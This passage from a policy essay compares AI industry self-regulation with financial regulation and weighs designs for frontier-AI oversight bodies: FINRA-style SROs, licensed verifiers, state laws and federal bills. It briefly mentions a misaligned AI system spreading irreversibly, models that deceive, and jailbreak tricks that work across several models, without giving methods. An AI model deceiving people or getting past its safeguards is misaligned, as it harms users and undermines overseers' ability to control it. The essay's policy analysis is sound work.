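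Mehta expects such gaming and borrows the Basel floor, which prevents a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure produced by the standard method. For AI, an evaluator would score each model from standard tables, and the developer would publish that score beside its own. But a bank's accounts have to balance, which an auditor can check, and Mehta concedes that there is no equivalent accounting identity for a model's capabilities.

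The comparison is out of date on one point, because AI developers can no longer decline all oversight. They can ignore the White House Accord, much as the investment banks could leave the SEC's programme, but they can't opt out of the laws in California and the European Union. The biggest gap in oversight is in systems that developers build only for their own use, which Mehta says remain largely outside any formal regime.

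### Differences that could help

There are far fewer frontier developers than brokers. Thomas expects an industry body for AI to have perhaps a dozen members, while FINRA has more than 3,000, and a fraudster like Bernie Madoff would find it harder to hide in the smaller group. Ball (2025) likewise thinks, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that the small number makes the field "relatively legible to the law". However, a small group can easily organise its lobbying, and Thomas acknowledges that each member would have outsized influence. The SEC's voluntary programme supervised only five banks and still failed, so small numbers don't help much if the supervisor is unwilling to act.

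AI also has no long-established American regulator for the industry to capture. No agency depends on developers' fees as the thrift regulator depended on Washington Mutual's, and few officials have spent years on friendly terms with the companies they inspect. But this also means there are few experienced inspectors. CAISI, the federal body that evaluates AI models, has no power to make developers report incidents. Self-regulation in the nuclear industry relied on an agency that could shut down a reactor, so self-regulation is probably less likely to work in AI without a strong regulator.

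Some developers are asking for binding rules, whereas mortgage lenders lobbied against them. Gruver suspects that the leading companies want government regulation because it would protect them from newcomers. Thomas doubts that rules would add much to the barrier that training costs already create. Either way, a request for regulation is weak evidence of how strict the rules will be. For example, the five investment banks wanted a supervisor in 2004, but the arrangement they got allowed them to withdraw from supervision.

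These requests are also evidence that self-regulation is unreliable. A developer that says it can't slow down unless its rivals do is admitting that competition may lead it to break its own promises.

### The expectation of a rescue

Deposit insurance protects customers when a bank fails, but it also gives them less reason to care whether the bank takes risks. Investors in AI developers have no such protection, so they should watch more carefully, though mainly for threats to their own money. Mehta notes that no market continually reprices a developer's safety risks the way lenders reprice a bank's debt.

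Investors may still expect the government to step in. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that federal loan guarantees could make its data centres cheaper to finance. According to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), she withdrew the idea within days. Altman said the company did not want guarantees, and officials told Bloomberg that a government backstop was not under consideration. But such promises are hard to keep in a crisis. In September 2008 the American authorities let Lehman Brothers fail, then almost immediately rescued AIG.

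The government might also become a shareholder. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October President Trump said of taking such stakes, "I might." A government that owned part of a developer would lose money whenever it delayed one of the company's models.

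A rescue is less likely after some kinds of disaster than others. The government may want to save an AI developer that runs out of money in a market crash, but if the developer's model kills people, the public may want the government to punish it. Trout points out that developers who expect a backlash are less likely to count on a bailout, and expecting one should make them more careful.

### Differences that make AI harder

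Financial regulators have data from past crises, whereas AI regulators have no comparable history, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Trout described the science of testing for dangerous capabilities as no more than about a year old in 2025. This limited experience is a good reason not to write one particular test into law, and a reason to involve the developers who understand the models best. But it also makes a developer's overly generous assessment harder to disprove. More data isn't always enough, since the rating agencies had decades of it and still misjudged mortgage securities.

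Some harms from AI may also be irreversible. A central bank can lend money to stop a panic, but Mehta sees no equivalent if a misaligned AI system spreads. A developer also can't recall model weights after someone has stolen and copied them. Thomas concludes that regulators must act before a model is released, because courts would act too late. Irreversibility makes each failure of self-regulation more serious, though not more likely. Finance got many of its stricter rules only after a crash, but after an irreversible AI harm there might be no chance to correct the rules. Many AI failures are less serious, and a developer can often fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers.

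National security gives the government reasons to want fast AI progress even without industry lobbying. Gruver, for example, warns that federal control would give China an unassailable lead. Political support for home ownership before 2008 was similar in that it did not depend on lobbying. However, national security is also a reason to protect model weights and to test whether models can help with weapons. Mehta warns that officials could misuse a safety regulator's powers to spy on developers, demand secret access to their systems or punish companies that fall out of political favour. Most comparisons with finance ignore this danger.

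Regulators also disagree more about their goals in digital policy than in finance. Paech observes that after 2008 financial supervisors could at least agree on stability, whereas digital regulators have to weigh privacy, competition, free expression and innovation against one another.

### Is one crisis enough to support a general rule?

One crisis is weak evidence of how often self-regulation fails. Suppose someone starts out treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After seeing one failure, they should raise their estimate of the chance that the next case fails only from 50% to 67%. They should raise it by less if they chose the case because it was a famous failure, as most people do with 2008.

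The better answer to this objection is that several of the mechanisms the argument describes also appear in other industries and periods, so it doesn't need to rest on the 2008 crisis. Some of this evidence comes from studies that could distinguish cause from coincidence.

| Prediction about AI | Evidence from elsewhere | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors that a developer chooses and pays will be too lenient | Bond ratings in the 1970s; Gujarat's factory audits; website privacy seals | Mechanism in several industries |
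| Developers will drop costly promises when nobody can enforce them | Chemical companies' code; website privacy; DNA-order screening | Mechanism in several industries, though with weaker evidence |
| Developers will understate risks when high estimates cost them money | German banks' default estimates | Well-tested mechanism, mainly in banking |
| Fear of a shared bad reputation will make developers police one another | Nuclear operators, with a strong regulator behind them | Mostly one industry |
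| Trouble at one developer will spread to the rest | Bank failures | Mostly resemblance |
| Requirements modelled on bank capital will restrain developers | Bank regulation | Resemblance |

The mechanisms suggest that self-regulation will fail where a promise is expensive to keep and outsiders can't easily check it. They give much less reason to expect failure where safety also attracts customers. The audit evidence is the strongest because the Gujarat experiment randomly assigned factories to the old and new rules.

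There is much less evidence for the prediction about trouble spreading. Banks fail together because they lend to each other and own the same assets, so one bank's losses become another's. AI developers may have similar but weaker links. Mehta suggests that a trick for getting past one model's safeguards could work on several others, and that developers depend on many of the same cloud providers, but accepts that nobody has yet measured how much these links matter.

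The risk is better established for banks that *use* AI. Paech reports that the OECD and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, have named AI as a possible new source of systemic risk, because banks that rely on the same models may all buy or sell at once. That is a reason to supervise how banks use AI, but it is little evidence of whether developers can regulate themselves.

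AI requirements modelled on bank capital have the weakest support. Capital absorbs a bank's losses whatever their cause, so it helps even when the bank has misjudged its risks, whereas extra hours of safety testing don't help if the tests miss the danger. Mehta acknowledges the objection that such requirements could give false assurance by looking rigorous without working, and proposes trial exercises to check whether they work. Until someone runs those exercises, the success of capital rules in banking is little reason to expect similar requirements to succeed in AI.

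## Which kinds of oversight body could resist capture by AI developers?

An AI oversight body needs money, leaders, access to the models and some power to stop dangerous ones. Developers can try to influence it through any of these, so proposals are easiest to compare by who pays for the body, who appoints its leaders, who gets access to the models and who can block a release. Much of the American debate in 2026 has been about whether to copy FINRA, which polices stockbrokers.

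### How FINRA works

American brokerages must join FINRA to do business, and their brokers must register with it. Thomas points out that FINRA's rules therefore cover at least one side of nearly every securities trade in the country. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget.

FINRA writes the rules, but a major change needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect immediately, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC also sets the rules for FINRA's board and currently requires a majority of its directors to be independent of the industry.

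FINRA inspects its members and investigates suspected breaches. It can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or ban it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also bring its own case if FINRA fails to act.

In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court found that it is probably unconstitutional for a private body to use that power unsupervised. An industry-run AI body that wanted to ban a model might also have to wait for a public agency to review the decision.

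### Has FINRA kept brokers honest?

In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted the shares of many large companies in odd eighths of a dollar. Prices then moved in steps of 12.5 cents, so avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. A customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them back lost at least $250, when the loss could have been $125. FINRA's predecessor was responsible for policing those dealers, and the SEC responded by requiring it to have more varied boards, with seats for the public.

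Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in December 2008, is the best-known failure. Madoff had once chaired Nasdaq, and FINRA and its predecessor had regularly examined his brokerage. He ran the fraud through his investment-advice business, which FINRA had no authority to inspect. Even so, a review that FINRA commissioned found that its examiners had come across facts they should have pursued. Direct regulation by the SEC did no better. The SEC had the authority to inspect the advice business and had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992, but its own investigations missed the fraud. The case is clearer evidence of weak inspection than of capture.

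More recent complaints are about leniency. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" and did not use it on any firm in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that works on securities lawsuits, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them than comply. If proper compliance costs $20 million a year, for example, and skimping on it brings a $30 million fine once every three years, breaking the rules is cheaper because the fines average only $10 million a year.

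The SEC has repeatedly compared the FINRA model with the alternatives and concluded, according to Thomas, that the model's expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. But the SEC has an interest in that conclusion, because without FINRA it would have to inspect more than 3,000 brokerages itself.

### A FINRA for AI loses its government supervisor

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI oversight body modelled on FINRA. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggested that the industry should provide most of the money and that the board should include independent experts and people from open-source AI. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as "frontier". It would test those models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and deception. At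 first it would consult the developers on its tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

Developers would at first share models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". This wording seems to set a maximum, so a company might comply by handing over a model two days before launch. Passing the tests would become a condition of release in the United States once the process had proved "effective and robust", but Hassabis did not say who would decide this. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but wanted a clear timetable for making the scheme compulsory.

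Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei all supported outside testing and a body that could limit access to dangerous models. Even David Sacks, who usually opposes AI regulation, preferred this approach to direct government control. They probably agreed partly because the proposal left the hardest choices open.

The White House was soon considering its own version, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop and the SEC would have overseen, but the plan stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both accounts may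 be right. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, there was no public sign that it had opened.

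| Feature | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Undecided |
| Approval of rules by a public agency | Yes, by the SEC | No |
| Independent majority on the board | Required | Not announced |
| Inspections | Routine | Planners disagree over whether it should test models itself |
| Penalties | From fines to permanent bans | Not announced |
| Appeal to an agency and the courts | Yes | Not announced |

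As planned, the Standards Authority would be an industry code rather than a supervised SRO. It would set standards for testing and incident reports, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier safety promises, and certify auditors. This work could be useful, but six developers have promised under the White House Accord to hire external auditors by 31 December, so they may well choose auditors before the Standards Authority can certify any.

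A private body can be effective without legal powers of its own. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate, had an insurer and a federal agency to back it up. The Standards Authority might get similar backing if insurers charged uncertified developers more, or if a state accepted audits only from auditors the Authority had certified. Nobody has announced such an arrangement.

### Thomas's compulsory version

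Thomas proposes that Congress create a new supervising agency and require every large frontier developer to join a self-regulatory organization (SRO). The SRO would grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that included every major American developer except xAI in April 2026. A model that scored above a danger threshold would need further tests before release. If a company released the model without them, the SRO could suspend it and fine the company, and the agency could sue if the SRO did nothing.

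Compulsory membership removes the main weakness of the SEC's old programme for investment banks, which was that the banks could leave. It also keeps a cautious developer from losing customers to a competitor that skips the tests.

Having few members would also make the body depend heavily on each one's fees. If a dozen developers shared the costs equally, each would provide more than 8% of the budget, and the largest would presumably pay more. The thrift regulator got 12% to 15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual. An AI developer couldn't take its fees elsewhere as a bank could, but it could still lobby to have them cut. Congress could reduce that risk by setting the fees in law.

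Thomas would also give each company a seat on the board. With 12 companies, an independent majority would require 13 directors who understand frontier AI and have no ties to the industry. Thomas wants strong independent representation but doesn't say how to find these people.

He suggests that developers lend safety staff to the SRO, much as utilities lend inspectors to INPO. This is harder in AI. Most American utilities were regional monopolies when INPO began, so an inspector from another utility did not work for a competitor. An OpenAI engineer who examined an unreleased Google model would learn things useful to OpenAI. Borrowed staff could help write the tests, but the SRO would need permanent staff to run them.

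### Can developers choose their own verifiers?

Several proposals would have the government license private verifiers and let developers choose among them:

- *Regulatory markets.* A public expert group sets standards and licenses auditors. A developer needs an auditor's approval to release a model.
- *Private governance.* Under Dean Ball's 2025 proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, developers can choose to join a government-authorised private body. Members get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.
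- *California's SB 813.* This bill would create a state commission to license verifiers, who could grant the companies they approve some protection from liability.

Ball wants several private bodies to compete on cost, methods and standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, also favours "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to Capitol Releases. The danger is that developers will pick the most lenient body, as banks did when they shopped for credit ratings.

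Ball's proposal addresses this by letting the government withdraw the whole body's authorisation if one member's failure is bad enough, which would remove every member's legal protection. Companies should therefore prefer a strict body. Thomas objects that peer pressure would be weak in a body with only a few members. The government might also hesitate to withdraw authorisation, since doing so to a body with ten members would expose nine companies to lawsuits because of something the tenth had done.

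Requiring two verifiers would help less than it seems. Suppose a verifier who wants repeat business overlooks a dangerous result 30% of the time. If two verifiers' lapses were independent, both would overlook it only 9% of the time. But verifiers who want to please the same customer are likely to be lenient with the same models, which could push the figure back towards 30%. Similarly, AAA securities with two ratings turned out no safer than those with one.

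A better remedy is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. A public body could assign verifiers at random and set their fees, as Gujarat did with its factory auditors. Thomas argues that under regulatory markets, the expert group would have to repeat the auditors' work to judge its quality. But the duplication could be modest, since re-checking a random 20% of measurements was enough in Gujarat.

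In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally cautious about new regulation, also worries about repeating the rating agencies' mistakes. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods. Manufacturers pay for those tests too, but insurers and shops rely on the results, and people soon learn that a test was wrong when a heater fails. Errors in AI tests for rare catastrophes would not be corrected so quickly.

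### Keeping the industry's money away from the standards

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose dividing the work of a FINRA-style body into three separately funded parts. Money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, for its national-security expertise, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, for its work on civil rights.

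If standard-setters were funded from a neutral source, a developer that disliked a standard could not threaten to stop paying the people who wrote it. But Nguyen and colleagues don't say where that money would come from. Governments could provide it, though a legislature can cut a budget under pressure from the industry. Private donors may have conflicts of interest. Jaan Tallinn, for example, is a major funder of AI safety work and was an early investor in Anthropic.

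Nguyen and colleagues' other main proposal is to tie funding to access through multi-year agreements that cover both, including access to models that developers use only internally. An evaluator usually sees a model only when the developer allows it, under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time, so a developer can punish a critical evaluator by not inviting them back. According to Lorica, Anthropic has already given researchers from METR access similar to an employee's, but evaluators have a reason to soften their criticism when a company can withdraw their access.

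Independence also doesn't solve the technical problem of how to evaluate AI systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that a federal framework proposed by OpenAI relies on severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits whose methods do not exist yet. Nguyen and colleagues agree that the science is immature. They would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model, and would label early results as provisional. But judging a process leaves more room for discretion than reading a score, and bank examiners differed most where they had the most discretion.

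### State laws and federal bills

The states have gone furthest in making rules compulsory, but their rules mostly require disclosure. California's law makes safety frameworks compulsory, protects whistleblowers and gives large developers 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum first fine is less than one day's revenue for any of them. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If developers can pick lenient auditors, those audits will have the same weakness as issuer-paid ratings.

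In the summer, Congress was moving towards overriding these laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that a draft released in June could block the three states' rules for frontier developers. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to let states go further than federal law. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition also asked for compulsory independent audits and for the government, rather than companies, to set safety standards.

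By December, three serious proposals were before Congress, and none overrode stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in other ways:

- *The FRONTIER Act* sets no binding federal safety standards. Its sponsors introduced the original version in July with support from both parties.
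- *The MONITOR Act* requires approval before a developer can release an advanced model.
- *The SAFE AI Act*, still a discussion draft, puts government evaluators inside the companies and makes developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in June that AI regulation could follow the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, according to SiliconANGLE. His fuller plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), includes compulsory outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would let the government block risky training as well as releases. Power over releases alone would not cover models that a developer can use internally for months before the public sees them.

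Putting evaluators inside a company solves the access problem, but they may become deferential, as some supervisors at the New York Fed thought their colleagues had. Much depends on who employs the evaluators. The Boeing engineers who approved designs for the aviation regulator, for example, reported to Boeing's managers. Regular rotation would also help, because a lenient team would be easier to spot if two teams took turns at the same developer, as state and federal bank examiners do.

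Whether a regulator must approve each release or merely has the power to block it may matter more than any other difference. If a release goes ahead unless the regulator objects, a captured regulator can help a developer by doing nothing, which leaves little evidence. If a release needs approval, as in the MONITOR Act, someone has to sign a decision, and the law can require them to publish their reasons. But a regulator could also delay approval to punish a company that is out of political favour, or to protect established developers from a newcomer. A deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would limit that, but an understaffed regulator might then approve models it had barely examined.

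| Design | Who pays? | Who appoints? | Who sees the models? | Who can block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned Standards Authority | Probably developers | The founding companies, at first | Undecided | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Thomas's SRO | Developers, through fees | Developers, plus independent directors an agency approves | The SRO | The SRO; the agency through the courts |
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The chosen verifier | The verifier, in regulatory markets only |
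| Nguyen and colleagues' plan | Outsiders for standards, developers for tools | Not specified | Independent evaluators, by long-term agreement | Not specified |
| State laws | Developers bear the compliance costs | State officials enforce the law | Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | No regulator |
| Federal bills | Presumably taxpayers | The federal government | Government evaluators | The federal government |
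| Amodei's plan | Not specified | Not specified | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | The federal government |

### Open models, small companies and antitrust

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He says he wants guardrails too, and that the dispute is over who writes them. The Standards Authority would decide which models count as frontier, so its founders could help decide which of their competitors face its tests.

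For now the danger may instead be that some developers are left out. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Leaving them out spares them the cost, but it also leaves their models unchecked and would give them little say in standards that may apply to them later. Reserving board seats for them, as Hassabis suggests, would help give them a say.

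Exempting small developers is fairly easy if the threshold uses revenue or spending. A threshold based on a model's abilities is harder to get right, because today's frontier model will look ordinary in a year or two, and rules written for large companies may then apply to start-ups. Ball would therefore regulate the largest companies rather than individual models. This approach could miss a dangerous model that a small company built cheaply. Hassabis's benchmarks would catch such a model if the body updated them often enough.

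Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are harder for every kind of oversight body to control because nobody can recall the copies, so any effective check has to come before release. But a rule on American releases can't stop a foreign developer from putting its weights online, and Kahn notes that it wouldn't cover a model that another government built for its own military.

Congress has authorised FINRA to make competitors follow common rules, but the Standards Authority has no such protection from antitrust law, so it may be too cautious to punish a company for skipping tests. A collective slowdown, which Hassabis says his proposed body could coordinate if necessary, would carry even greater antitrust risk. But a broad exemption could protect a real cartel, and Nasdaq dealers kept their spreads wide even under a supervised SRO. A narrower exemption could cover only safety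 rules that a public agency has approved after public comment, and exclude any agreement about prices.

### Evaluators who might want a job at the company

Most people who can test a frontier model well either work for a developer or could earn much more by joining one. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough of them. One of the better arguments for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) is that it can pay market wages because it isn't bound by government pay scales.

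Higher pay doesn't stop evaluators from hoping for an even better job. Patent examiners favoured firms that might hire them, including firms that never did, so it isn't enough to bar evaluators from testing companies they are already negotiating with about a job. With only a dozen developers, almost every company an evaluator tests is a possible employer.

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, which bars officials from certain work for a while after they leave. Senior American officials generally can't lobby their old agency for a year, but this restriction applies only above a certain salary. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by the finance researchers Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, found that salaries bunch just below the threshold, which suggests that some officials give up pay to avoid the restriction. A rule based on pay may also discourage good people from taking senior posts.

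A long ban could be especially hard on AI researchers, whose knowledge goes stale after a year away from the frontier. Paying evaluators during the ban would make it easier to accept. Nguyen and colleagues would instead make evaluation a lasting career, with scholarships in return for public service and rules on conflicts of interest. This would probably take years to produce enough evaluators. Random assignment and re-checks could start sooner, and they make favours harder to arrange even when an evaluator is willing.

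Rules about officials' previous employers also have drawbacks. CAISI, the federal body that evaluates AI models, lost its director in July 2026 after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would rule out many of the people who know how to do the job.

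### If the government body is captured

CAISI's troubles also show that a public agency can lose its independence without industry influence. Kahn links the director's departure to a struggle within the administration over who should lead on AI. Under the June draft in Congress, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who could face pressure to please the White House regardless of what the developers wanted.

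The Commerce Department is an awkward place for a safety regulator because its main job is to promote American business. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, had a similar conflict. A separate agency, which Thomas prefers, would avoid that conflict but take longer to build.

State laws provide some protection against a weak federal regulator, as long as Congress leaves them in place. Banks weakened supervision by changing their charters to switch regulators. A developer that does business in California and New York can't switch regulators this way, because it has to obey both states' laws as well as federal law. Overlapping laws duplicate work, though, and the states' rules may conflict.

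Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice a captured regulator. Tests of whether a model can help make weapons will produce findings that nobody should publish. Nguyen and colleagues expect any body with access to every developer's unreleased models to become a target for spies. They propose deciding in advance what is public, what only the developer sees and what is classified, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set limits.

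### Paying someone to argue for the public

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed including a public-interest group in regulators' dealings with industry, an arrangement they called "tripartism". The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and be able to sue or prosecute under the same law if the regulator failed to act. A company that wanted a favour would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator.

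A funded advocate deals directly with the problem Olson described, because it can follow technical rules that aren't worth most people's time. It would also help with the information overload that worries Wagner.

Many American states have a consumer advocate, an official who argues for household customers when an electric utility asks to raise its prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators tended to allow utilities lower profits in states with such an advocate, though other differences between the states may explain part of that result. It is also easier to agree on lower utility profits as a goal than on safe AI, because one group may worry about biological weapons and another about discrimination or jobs.

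The advocate could be captured too. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted groups to compete for the role, so that a rival could replace any group that grew too close to the industry. But competition would also give each group a reason to attack every compromise, including sensible ones.

In AI, the advocate would need to see secret test results. The court that approves American intelligence surveillance is a partial precedent. Since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue points the government might not raise. An AI regulator could do the same, and could let the advocate ask for a second evaluation by a different team before a release. None of the main proposals for AI includes an advocate with all three of Ayres and Braithwaite's powers. Nguyen and colleagues' plan comes closest, since it reserves seats for public-interest groups and protects funding for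 assessments of rights such as privacy.
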